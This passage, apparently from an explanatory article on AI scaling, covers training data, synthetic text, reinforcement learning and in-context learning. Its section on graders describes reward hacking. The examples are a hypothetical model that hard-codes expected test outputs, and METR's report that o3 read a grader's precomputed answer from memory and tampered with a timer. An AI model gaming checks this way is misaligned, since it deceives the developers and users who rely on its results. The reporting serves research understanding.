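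This extrapolation, which would be bad news for large developers, is shaky. Qin and colleagues' largest model had 600 million parameters. When they fitted the law to their two smallest model sizes and used it to predict the loss of the larger ones, the predictions were typically off by about 8%. Muennighoff and colleagues' comparison at 8.7 billion parameters also suggests that the law overstates the harm from repeating text. With Qin and colleagues' constants, the law predicts that making four passes over the same text instead of using new text would raise the loss by about 2%, four times the measured increase. The two teams used different text, so this is only a rough check.

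### Text written by models

Models can produce text in almost any quantity. In 2024, OpenAI's models reportedly wrote 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. Such synthetic text is useful for further scaling only if models can learn something from it that they could not learn from the original text.

One common method is to rewrite existing documents. Qin and colleagues used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to rewrite each web document up to 16 times, as questions, math problems, lists of frequently asked questions or tables. A page about a volcano might become a table of its eruptions and a set of questions about them. The facts stay the same, but the new model trains on them in several forms and has to predict them from different contexts.

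Rewriting text worked better than repeating it for small models with little training text. The extrapolated scaling law predicts that rewriting stops helping models with 7 billion parameters or more once they have at least four times the text that the Chinchilla ratio calls for. This may be partly because a small model did the rewriting, and its output may have contained little that a much larger model could learn from.

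Qin and colleagues cite two other studies that found larger gains. In one, by Maini and colleagues, rephrasing web pages made pretraining about three times faster. In the other, by Kang and colleagues, a mix with about 30% rephrased text made it five to ten times faster. These figures measure savings in compute, so they do not show that training needs only a third or a tenth of the human text.

Developers can also generate text based on a small set of trusted sources. The newsletter *Generating persistent, editable 3D worlds* describes SYNTH, a synthetic dataset in which every text traces back to Wikipedia articles. A 321-million-parameter model trained on fewer than 200 billion SYNTH tokens had the best results for its size on several major tests.

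Synthetic text helps most clearly in mathematics and programming, because a program can check the answers. A model can attempt a problem a hundred times, and the developer can keep only the correct solutions. The check adds information that the model did not have. Most prose has no similar check, and Villalobos and colleagues were unsure in 2024 whether the success in checkable subjects would carry over to others.

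### Model collapse

Training on a model's output can also make the next model worse. Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text generated by the previous one, and found that the output became more uniform and less realistic, an effect called model collapse.

Models trained on text written by earlier models can get worse, partly because rare subjects drop out by chance. Suppose one sentence in a million mentions a certain village, and each model learns from a million sentences written by its predecessor. The chance that none of them mentions the village is about 37%. A model that simply copied the frequencies in its training text would then never mention it again. After ten rounds, about 84% of equally rare subjects would be gone. Real language models can produce sentences that were not in their training text, so they lose rare subjects less abruptly, but the loss still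 builds up from one model to the next.

The calculation depends on discarding the original text after the first round. If every model also trains on the original million sentences, the village can't disappear from the training data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that collapse occurs when synthetic text replaces real text, and that adding synthetic text to the real text avoids it.

Kim and colleagues' results support the reply. They had a model with 300 million parameters write new text, then trained a fresh model of the same size on that text mixed with the original. The new model clearly outperformed the first. When an ensemble of eight models wrote the text, a single small model trained on it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. However, they tested only one round of generating text and training on it, and a mixture that prevents collapse may still be less useful than the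 same amount of new human text.

Developers do not always control the mixture of human and model-written text in their training data. Newer web crawls contain more text written by models, often unlabeled, and filters cannot reliably remove it. Developers can still use the human text in older crawls. Teaching models about recent events and new subjects is harder, because models write a growing share of the pages that cover them.

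### Has pretraining slowed down?

Better text selection has so far mattered a great deal. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on pairings of model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. The newer collections reduced the compute needed for a given test result by a factor of 12, and the newer designs by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a fifty-millionth of Grok 4's compute, and text is never scarce at that scale. The result shows that the same number of tokens can be worth much more or less depending on the text, but it doesn't show how long such gains can continue.

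Companies' published pretraining losses show no sign of a text shortage. In November 2026, Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) gave loss figures for OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss had fallen by about 0.02 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.16 a year since then. Two weeks later, Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) showed that Anthropic's pretraining loss has also kept falling.

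But OpenAI measured the loss on code from its own codebase. Code is among the easiest kinds of text to generate and check, so a model could keep improving at code for years after its developer runs out of new prose.

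## What changed when compute moved to reinforcement learning?

If a program can check a model's answers, developers can use that program to train the model directly as well as to filter synthetic text. Since 2024, developers have moved much of their compute into this kind of reinforcement learning, and their models have become much better at mathematics and programming. Pretraining loss does not reflect these gains because developers measure it before reinforcement learning starts.

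### Sixteen attempts at one problem

How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are multiples of 3 or of 5, but not of both? There are 33 multiples of 3, 20 multiples of 5 and 6 multiples of both, so the answer is 33 + 20 − 2 × 6 = 41. To use this problem for reinforcement learning, a developer needs only the question and the number 41. Training then goes like this:

1. The model writes 16 attempts, each with some reasoning and a final answer. The attempts differ because the program picks each token at random, following the model's probabilities.
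2. A checking program compares each final answer with 41 and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Suppose 4 attempts are right. The other 12 answer 47 or 53, because they subtracted the shared multiples only once or not at all.
3. The training program subtracts the average reward, 0.25, from each reward. The right attempts now score +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.
4. It adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in the right attempts become more likely and the tokens in the wrong ones less likely.
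5. The updated model attempts the next problems.

Reinforcement learning rewards the model for correct answers without showing it worked solutions. If attempts that double-check a result are right more often, double-checking becomes more common. But an attempt that reaches the correct answer through two errors that cancel out earns the same reward as a sound one.

If all 16 attempts succeed, or all fail, every score in step 3 is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This is one reason developers start from a pretrained model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* points out that a language model with random parameters would almost never earn a reward.

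### From a few per cent to half

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first well-known model of this kind. DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1 and a related experimental model, R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning without training on example answers. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute, and that OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1.

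xAI made a similar jump in July 2025. It said that Grok 4's reinforcement learning took ten times as much compute as Grok 3's, as Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. That made it about equal to pretraining, according to TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier* (2025), which calls this a first for the industry.

It is unclear what "equal" means here, because TBPN Digest refers to equal compute in one place and equal spending in another. The two can differ by a factor of two or more. In reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time generating attempts one token at a time, which leaves a lot of their arithmetic capacity idle. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve 15–35% of their top speed in pretraining but only 5–20% in reinforcement learning. At the middle of each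 range, reinforcement learning would perform half as many operations as pretraining in the same chip time. Counted in operations, R1-Zero's 3.75% would be less than 2%.

Some developers have since used more compute for post-training than was used to pretrain the base model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* describes one such case, a coding model built on the same pretrained model as its predecessor but given 20 times as much reinforcement learning.

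The best figures for 2026 cover whole companies. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, shows estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis for all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute:

| Share of the two companies' compute | Early 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 67% | 7% |
| Post-training, including reinforcement learning | 5% | 55% |

The figures for the later quarters are projections. They show how the two companies allocate their chips, including those used for experiments and unreleased models, so they do not mean that a typical model gets eight times as much post-training as pretraining.

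One reason reinforcement learning takes so much compute is that attempts have become much longer. Lambert cites data from Microsoft AI on a million attempts from one day of a training run. The median attempt took 7 minutes for mathematics and science problems. For software engineering, it took 93 minutes and 249 rounds of action and response.

### A curve with a ceiling

Pretraining loss follows a power law. Results in reinforcement learning are success rates, which cannot go above 100%, so they need a different curve. Khatri and colleagues looked for one in experiments that took more than 400,000 chip-hours.

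They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems, of which they held out 1,000 for testing. Each training step used 48 problems with 16 attempts at each. An attempt could run to about 14,000 tokens, so one step could involve up to 11 million tokens, over three times as many as one of GPT-3's pretraining batches. Every 100 steps, they measured the share of attempts at the held-out problems that succeeded. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

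R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the success rate after an amount C of reinforcement learning compute, and R₀ is the success rate at the start. A is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never reaches. C_mid is the compute that brings half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Their best method, which they call ScaleRL, had a ceiling of 0.61. With an invented starting rate of 0.21 and B set to 1, the curve gives:

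| Compute | Share of the possible gain | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of C_mid | 9% | 0.25 |
| C_mid | 50% | 0.41 |
| 10 × C_mid | 91% | 0.57 |
| 100 × C_mid | 99% | 0.61 |

In this example, the first tenfold increase adds 16 percentage points and the last adds about 3.

The curve predicted longer runs well. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 chip-hours of their largest run, and the next 50,000 closely followed the extrapolation. However, that is only a doubling of compute, whereas Meta extrapolated 3,800-fold when it planned the pretraining of Llama 3.1 405B.

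The ceiling of 0.61 is specific to one model, set of problems and training method. Using more precise numbers in the output layer, a seemingly minor change, raised it from 0.52. This reduced a mismatch between the chips that generate attempts and the chips that train on them, which calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a larger mixture-of-experts model in the same study overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

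The performance ceiling is also hard to estimate from a short run, because the curve flattens only after very long training, as *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* notes. That paper instead uses a straight line, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, show that both the flattening curve and the straight line can be reasonable approximations over part of a run. How well either predicted later results varied with the training problems and the test.

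### Pretraining still sets the starting point

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* studied pretraining and reinforcement learning together using chess, where a program can check every move. The researchers pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Models with a lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and models pretrained on more games improved faster.

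For a tiny chess model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. With a small budget, the base model was weak and most of its attempts were wasted, but as the budget grew, more pretraining helped less and less. Cursor found something similar with a large coding model. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush writes that lowering the model's pretraining loss improved its results after reinforcement learning.

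### One bit per attempt

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning is a very inefficient way for a model to learn. In pretraining, the model gets a training signal at every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it gets one only after writing a whole attempt, and that signal shows only whether the attempt succeeded.

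By a rough calculation, each token of pretraining text supplies about 2.9 bits of information when the loss is 2 nats. A verdict of right or wrong supplies at most one bit, and only if both outcomes were equally likely. For an attempt of 10,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 29,000 times less than in pretraining. If the model succeeds only once in a hundred attempts, the average verdict supplies 0.08 bits. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining.

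Counting bits ignores how useful each bit is. Many of the bits in pretraining text reflect details such as which of two synonyms a writer chose, while the single bit at the end of a reinforcement learning attempt concerns exactly what the developer wants. If a model always needed 10,000 times as much compute to learn the same thing through reinforcement learning, its curve would start later but rise just as steeply when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale. The curve would be flatter only if that multiple grew during training. Longer attempts could make it grow, because each one uses more compute but still yields only one bit.

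Ord's second argument relies on test results instead. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's published results for its reasoning models to compare two ways of improving them. Using 100 times as much compute for each answer improved results about as much as using 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning. A web version of the essay, *How well does RL scale*, extends the comparison to pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pretraining compute. Ord estimates that a similar gain from reinforcement learning alone would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning compute.

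Ord's figure of a million is an educated guess, as he admits, and it combines several rough estimates. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that there is little data and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3.

Ord has a stronger case when he says that early growth in reinforcement learning required little extra compute because it started from so little. Raising it from 3.75% of pretraining compute, as in R1-Zero, to 100% is a 27-fold increase, but it less than doubles total training compute. Another 27-fold increase would then multiply the total by 14. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as a developer's total compute.

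### More compute for each answer

Reinforcement learning also made it worthwhile to use more compute on each answer. A 20,000-token answer takes about 100 times as much compute as a 200-token one. Models used to gain little from writing more, but models like o1 learned during training to use the extra tokens to try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. OpenAI reported that o1's score on AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, rose with both training compute and compute per answer.

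The developer pays for training once but pays for long answers every time the model is used. Ord concludes that future gains from reinforcement learning will mostly require much longer answers, and therefore much higher running costs. Epoch AI thinks these higher costs may not last, because the price of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly.

Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, distinguishes two kinds of models. Some improve with more test-time compute only up to the largest amount they used per task in training, while others keep improving beyond it. Tillman thinks the ability to keep improving is more recent and that developers are still learning how to produce it. This ability also makes dangerous abilities harder to test for, because a model that fails a test with a small amount of compute might pass with an amount that nobody has tried.

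Another way to spend compute is to let a model make many attempts at the same problem, which also helps show what reinforcement learning does to the model. Cheng and colleagues trained two models, with 12 and 14 billion parameters, on 48,000 mathematics problems, then compared success on the first attempt with success on at least one of 1,024 attempts. Most often, training raised first-attempt success but lowered success over 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. The trained model was more reliable, but the base model could solve a wider range of problems given enough attempts.

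The pattern was different on tasks where the base model rarely succeeded. On a planning task called BoxNet, training raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first attempt, and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts.

Cheng and colleagues also sorted the attempts at 240 questions by strategy. In 16 attempts at a question, the base model used an average of 3.24 different strategies and the trained model used 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's attempts used a strategy that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 attempts, although the base model might have produced it with more tries. So reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses methods it already has, and it can make very rare ones common. Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition, since a method that appears once in a thousand attempts is of little use.

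### Equal loss, unequal ability

In December 2026 Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, compared models with nearly the same pretraining loss. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reproduced his figures. The ability score is Anthropic's version of an index by Epoch AI that combines many tests into one scale:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
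|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

(OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different text and in different units, so only models from the same company are comparable.)

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. The loss is measured on the base model, so post-training doesn't affect it. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, OpenAI used the GPT-4o base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and for 18 months its gains came from post-training alone.

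GPT-4.5, a larger model that OpenAI did not train to reason at length, scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, which shows that pretraining still mattered. But it scored 12 points less than o3, even though GPT-4.5 had the lower loss. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because o3 also used far more compute per answer than GPT-4o, and the developers improved other parts of post-training in the meantime. The effect of the extra compute per answer is hard to separate even in principle, since reinforcement learning taught the models to make good use of long answers.

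Outsiders can check the pattern on open-weight models. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, November 2026) tests it on 19 reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text newer than any of the models' training data. He then fitted a formula that predicts the finished model's score on Epoch AI's index from the base model's loss and the release date.

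Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). That is about 52% (interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models as a group. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on code instead of web pages. He is unsure whether it carries over to the leading companies' closed models, and 19 models is a small sample. The 6.9-point estimate also includes every improvement made after pretraining, not just reinforcement learning.

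The timing also fits, although this evidence is looser. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores on the index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents that help with research, but nostalgebraist suggests that it may simply come from switching to large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. The two explanations could both be true.

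### Hand-built tasks return

This kind of training resembles computer vision in the 2010s in some ways. Khatri and colleagues' training set of about 52,000 problems is smaller than MNIST's 60,000 handwritten digits, and each problem has a stated goal and a known answer. More compute means more passes over the same problems. With batches of 48, their longest run would have made almost seven passes. As in computer vision, a developer can hold out some of the problems and measure the model's success rate on them.

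People also build the tasks by hand again. A task now often comes as an environment, a simulated workplace with tools for the model and a program that grades the result. For *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at companies that build or use them. The first environments covered mathematics and coding, but builders increasingly imitate office work, such as filing reports or editing spreadsheets. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by the news site The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

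Reinforcement learning is only a partial return to the kind of supervised training used for AlexNet. The model still gets most of its knowledge from web text, and it generates its own training examples by attempting tasks. AlexNet learned from pictures that each came with a correct label, whereas in reinforcement learning any attempt that passes the grader is rewarded, even if it is wrong. When a task has no checkable answer, the grader is often another language model.

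Training a model towards a stated goal also doesn't reliably improve it at tasks the goal doesn't cover. Cheng and colleagues' two models always improved at mathematics, which they had trained on, but their scores in other subjects rose on some tests and fell on others. On many of these tests, one model improved while the other got worse, although both had trained on the same problems.

### When the grader is wrong

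In pretraining, the model is scored against the next token in the training text, which it can't change. Reinforcement learning relies instead on a grader to determine the reward, and the grader may accept work that misses the goal. When a model exploits this, researchers call it reward hacking.

Suppose a model has to repair a program, and the grader runs five tests. Fifteen of the model's 16 attempts try to fix the fault and fail. The last one leaves the fault in place and adds a line that returns the expected output for those five tests. It gets a reward of 1 and the average is 0.06, so its score is +0.94. The training program then makes that trick more likely, just as it would a real repair. Harder tasks increase the risk, because attempts at a real repair rarely succeed and a trick may be the only thing that earns a reward.

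In June 2025, METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's o3 engaged in reward hacking in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on a broader set of software tasks. A likely reason is that o3 could see the full scoring code in the research tasks. In one of them, it was supposed to make a program run faster. Instead, it searched the computer's memory for the correct answer that the grader had already calculated, returned that answer and interfered with the timer.

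METR tested the finished model, so its figures can't be used to tell which part of training produced the behavior. But developers see the problem during training. Barber and Denain's interviewees named reward hacking as a top concern and said that preventing it takes many rounds of revision. Anthropic runs thousands of environments, according to 机器之心, and Kaplan warns that heavy training can amplify a flaw in even one of them. He links some of the company's recently reported alignment incidents to faulty environments.

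Beyond individual tricks, a model might also learn to aim for whatever its grader rewards. OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research designed a test for this. They take copies of a model from different points in its reinforcement learning, train each one on invented documents about the preferences of its grader and of someone else, such as its users, and check whose preferences it follows. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce their results with Olmo 3 and found no such effect. Olmo 3 is a weak test of what happens at larger scales, because its post-training took only about nine days.

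## What did larger models learn that nobody trained them to do?

In 2020 OpenAI's researchers tested GPT-3 on arithmetic, trivia questions and unscrambling words. They had trained it only to predict the next token, with no separate training set for these tasks. GPT-3 could do many of them, and it usually did better when the prompt contained a few examples. Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning, meaning that the model picks up a task from the text in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) noted that the much smaller GPT-2 had mostly lacked this ability.

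Here is a prompt for one of the tasks, with invented examples:

```
Remove the symbols from each word.
l!a.n/t e!r.n = lantern
h.a/m!m e.r = hammer
o/r!c.h a/r!d =
```

The natural continuation is "orchard", so a model that predicts the text well also does the task. GPT-3 solved 8% of such puzzles with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred. The puzzles are harder than they look for GPT-3 because it receives text as tokens rather than single letters. It almost never managed to spell a reversed word forwards, with or without examples.

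### GPT-3's scores by model size

Brown and colleagues trained eight models of different sizes on 300 billion tokens each. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of them, on two-digit addition and on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions:

| Parameters | Addition: no examples | Addition: 1 example | Addition: 50 examples | Trivia: no examples | Trivia: 1 example | Trivia: 64 examples |
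|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 7.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.9 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 19.7 | 26.5 | 32.1 |
| 6.7 billion | 2.5 | 19.6 | 11.9 | 38.7 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| 13 billion | 15.4 | 73.0 | 55.5 | 41.8 | 51.3 | 57.5 |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100 | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |

The trivia scores rose fairly steadily with size, while addition barely worked below 6.7 billion parameters and was nearly perfect at 175 billion. The next section examines whether such jumps are as sudden as they look. More examples did not always help. The 13-billion-parameter model added more accurately after one example than after fifty.

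GPT-3 answered 71.2% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 68.0% for a system that had been trained on such questions and could look up documents. But GPT-3 did little better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

GPT-3 probably had not memorised the three-digit additions it was tested on. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of them and found only 17, yet the model got about 80% right. Many of its wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests it was trying to calculate the answers rather than recall them. With five-digit numbers, it was right less than 10% of the time.

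Two-digit sums stopped being a useful test of leading models long ago. By 2024 OpenAI was testing o1 on contest mathematics. Smaller models have improved too. Van Duijn and colleagues write that in-context learning first emerged at around 100 billion parameters, and that this threshold keeps falling. The threshold seems never to have been sharp, since the table shows that examples in the prompt raised the trivia score of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 20% to 32%.

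Newer tests of in-context learning require a model to absorb unfamiliar material and then apply it. *CL-bench* (February 2026) has 1,899 such tasks based on 500 texts, with more than 31,000 grading criteria. GPT-5.1, the best model tested at release, solved 23.7% of the tasks. Several stronger models have appeared since.

### Why predicting text rewards working out the task

Web text contains many unlabelled examples of tasks, such as those in glossaries, answer keys, conversion tables and lists of corrections. A model that can work out which task a document demonstrates will predict the rest of it better.

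Suppose half of the vocabulary lists in the training text translate English into German and half into Spanish. A list begins "bread -> Brot", and the next line is "milk ->". A model that ignores the first line can do no better than give "Milch" a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69. A model that uses the first line can give "Milch" almost 100%, which reduces the loss to nearly zero. The loss can be reduced in the same way on every later line. Training lowers the loss, so it favours parameters that use the earlier lines to identify the task.

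Similarly, a character's surname may appear hundreds of times in one novel and nowhere else, so a model predicts it best by using the earlier pages. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) summarises experiments by Chan and colleagues with sequences of labelled images. In-context learning grew stronger when the sequences had two properties that ordinary text also has: similar items came in clusters, and the meaning of a label changed from one sequence to the next.

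Variety in the training data also matters. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained small models to continue sequences of inputs and outputs from a hidden linear function, such as *y* = 3*a* − 2*b*. Models trained on functions that resembled each other could handle only similar ones, but with enough variety, the models switched to a solution that worked for linear functions in general.

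### Induction heads

Researchers have found part of the machinery. Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads, each of which copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a kind that completes repeated patterns. One of their examples is the opening of the first Harry Potter book, where "The Dursleys" splits into four tokens: "The", "D", "urs" and "leys". Suppose the name has already appeared once and the text has now reached "The Durs" again:

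1. In an early layer, one head has attached to every token a record of the token before it. The first "leys" therefore carries the information that it followed "urs".
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, "urs", with these records and finds a match at "leys".
3. It copies "leys" forward, which raises the probability that the model gives to "leys" as the next token.

The procedure does not depend on which tokens are involved, so it also works for a name that was never in the training text. It can also make predictions worse. After induction heads formed, Olsson and colleagues' models got better at predicting "leys" but worse at predicting the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

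"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. The difference was below 0.15 early in training and rose to roughly 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. At 0.4, the model typically gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as near the start. Induction heads formed during the same short phase, and the improvement was large enough to show as a bump in the overall loss curve.

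Olsson and colleagues also altered models to test whether induction heads cause in-context learning. The procedure above needs two layers, and one-layer models never formed induction heads or learned much from context. When the researchers changed the design so that a single layer could combine each token with the one before it, one-layer models also got better at learning from context. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. The team did not remove heads from its largest models, so the evidence there is only that induction heads formed at the same time as in-context learning improved.

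Aoyama and colleagues later found that the timing depends on the size of the training batches and not on the size of the model:

tokens until induction heads form ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

B is the number of passages in a batch and C is the number of tokens in each passage. For 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens. It held for models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Induction heads also needed text with enough repeated word pairs. None formed when passages were 16 tokens or shorter, or when only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair.

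*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) showed in theory that, for a simplified model and task, the time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the passage length. But in Aoyama and colleagues' experiments on real text, induction heads formed after fewer training steps when passages were longer, probably because the model sees more tokens in each step.

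### From copying to recognising a task

Induction heads do not explain all of GPT-3's results. Olsson and colleagues' measure of in-context learning was about the same for models of many sizes, but examples often helped GPT-3 much more than they helped smaller models. The two measures must therefore capture different things.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. A function vector head's output represents the task as a whole, such as "give the opposite". Researchers can record this output from a prompt with correct examples and insert it while the model processes a prompt whose example answers are scrambled. If the model then tends to answer correctly, the head was carrying information about the task.

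Switching off function vector heads greatly reduced the models' accuracy on tasks with ten examples in the prompt. In models above a billion parameters, switching off induction heads while keeping the strongest function vector heads reduced accuracy about as little as switching off heads at random. Many function vector heads began as induction heads and changed during training, but the reverse never happened. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that simple copying helps a model learn the more abstract method that replaces it.

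Copying still matters for some tasks. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing the induction heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their performance on made-up token sequences to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters became much worse but stayed above chance. Some of the removed heads may also have been function vector heads, since the experiment did not exclude those heads from removal.

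### Reasoning in steps

In 2022 researchers at Google found another way to get better answers from existing models, called chain-of-thought prompting. Each example in the prompt contains the intermediate steps as well as the question and answer, as a later edition of *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes it. The model then writes out its own steps before it answers.

Wei and colleagues, who introduced the method, found that it helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps, and often scored lower than when they answered directly. On GSM8K, the test of school-level word problems, the method raised the 540-billion-parameter PaLM's score from 18% to 57%. Kojima and colleagues soon showed that the method often worked without examples if "Let's think step by step" was added before the answer.

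The steps help because a model does a limited amount of arithmetic per token. To answer 17 × 24 at once, it has to do the whole multiplication before it writes the first token of the answer. If it first writes 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, it only has to add two numbers that are already in the text.

Nobody had trained these models to reason in steps on request, though their training text contained many worked solutions. Developers soon began to train them to do this directly, using step-by-step example answers and reinforcement learning, and models now reason at length without a special prompt. Such reasoning no longer requires 100 billion parameters. Khatri and colleagues' model does it with 8 billion.

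### Is in-context learning really learning?

Brown and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the prompt or recognised tasks it had seen in training. They suspected that this varied by task. Translation must be learned in training, since a few examples cannot teach a language, but unscrambling words seemed more likely to be learned from the prompt.

The trivia results suggest that GPT-3 used the examples to recognise the task rather than to learn it. On WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, it scored 14% without examples and 42% with 64 of them. The examples were about other facts, so GPT-3 must already have had the knowledge and needed the examples to show what kind of answer to give. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes in-context learning as a way to activate knowledge from pretraining. Min and colleagues found support for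 this view in 2022 when they shuffled the labels in the examples, so that a positive film review might be labelled "negative". Models often still classified new texts correctly, although a model learning the rule from those examples should have learned the wrong one.

Larger models follow the examples in their prompts more closely. Wei and colleagues found in 2023 that large models could work with labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, while smaller ones relied on what the labels usually mean. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) went further and used tasks built from random tokens. In one task, the prompt shows several short sequences, each followed by the token from a certain position in that sequence, and the model has to pick the token from the same position in a new sequence. The models could follow such patterns even though the training text is very unlikely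 to contain these sequences.

But the models did worse when the patterns consisted of rare tokens. A general rule such as "copy the second token" should work equally well for any token, so Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is more than memorisation but less than a true symbolic algorithm.

Similar evidence comes from outside language. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that repeatedly choose between options with unknown rewards. In the test, the best options were the opposite of those in training, and the agents still improved with experience while their parameters stayed frozen. They cannot have been repeating memorised choices, but they could have learned in training the general strategy of trying the options and keeping to the most rewarding one.

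Part of the dispute is about the word "learning". De Wynter (2026), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning, even though the model does not explicitly store what it observes and relies on both prior knowledge and the examples it is given. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) distinguishes the ability to pick the right known task from the ability to handle a new one, and finds that the choice of pretraining data involves a trade-off between them.

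Most of these results can be explained if models learn general procedures in pretraining, such as copying, matching and sorting into groups, and get the details from the prompt. A model may then have learned every step of a task in pretraining, even though the task as a whole is new. Learning from the prompt should also have limits, and *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that examples cannot help with a task that is totally unrelated to those in pretraining.

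### Testing becomes a search

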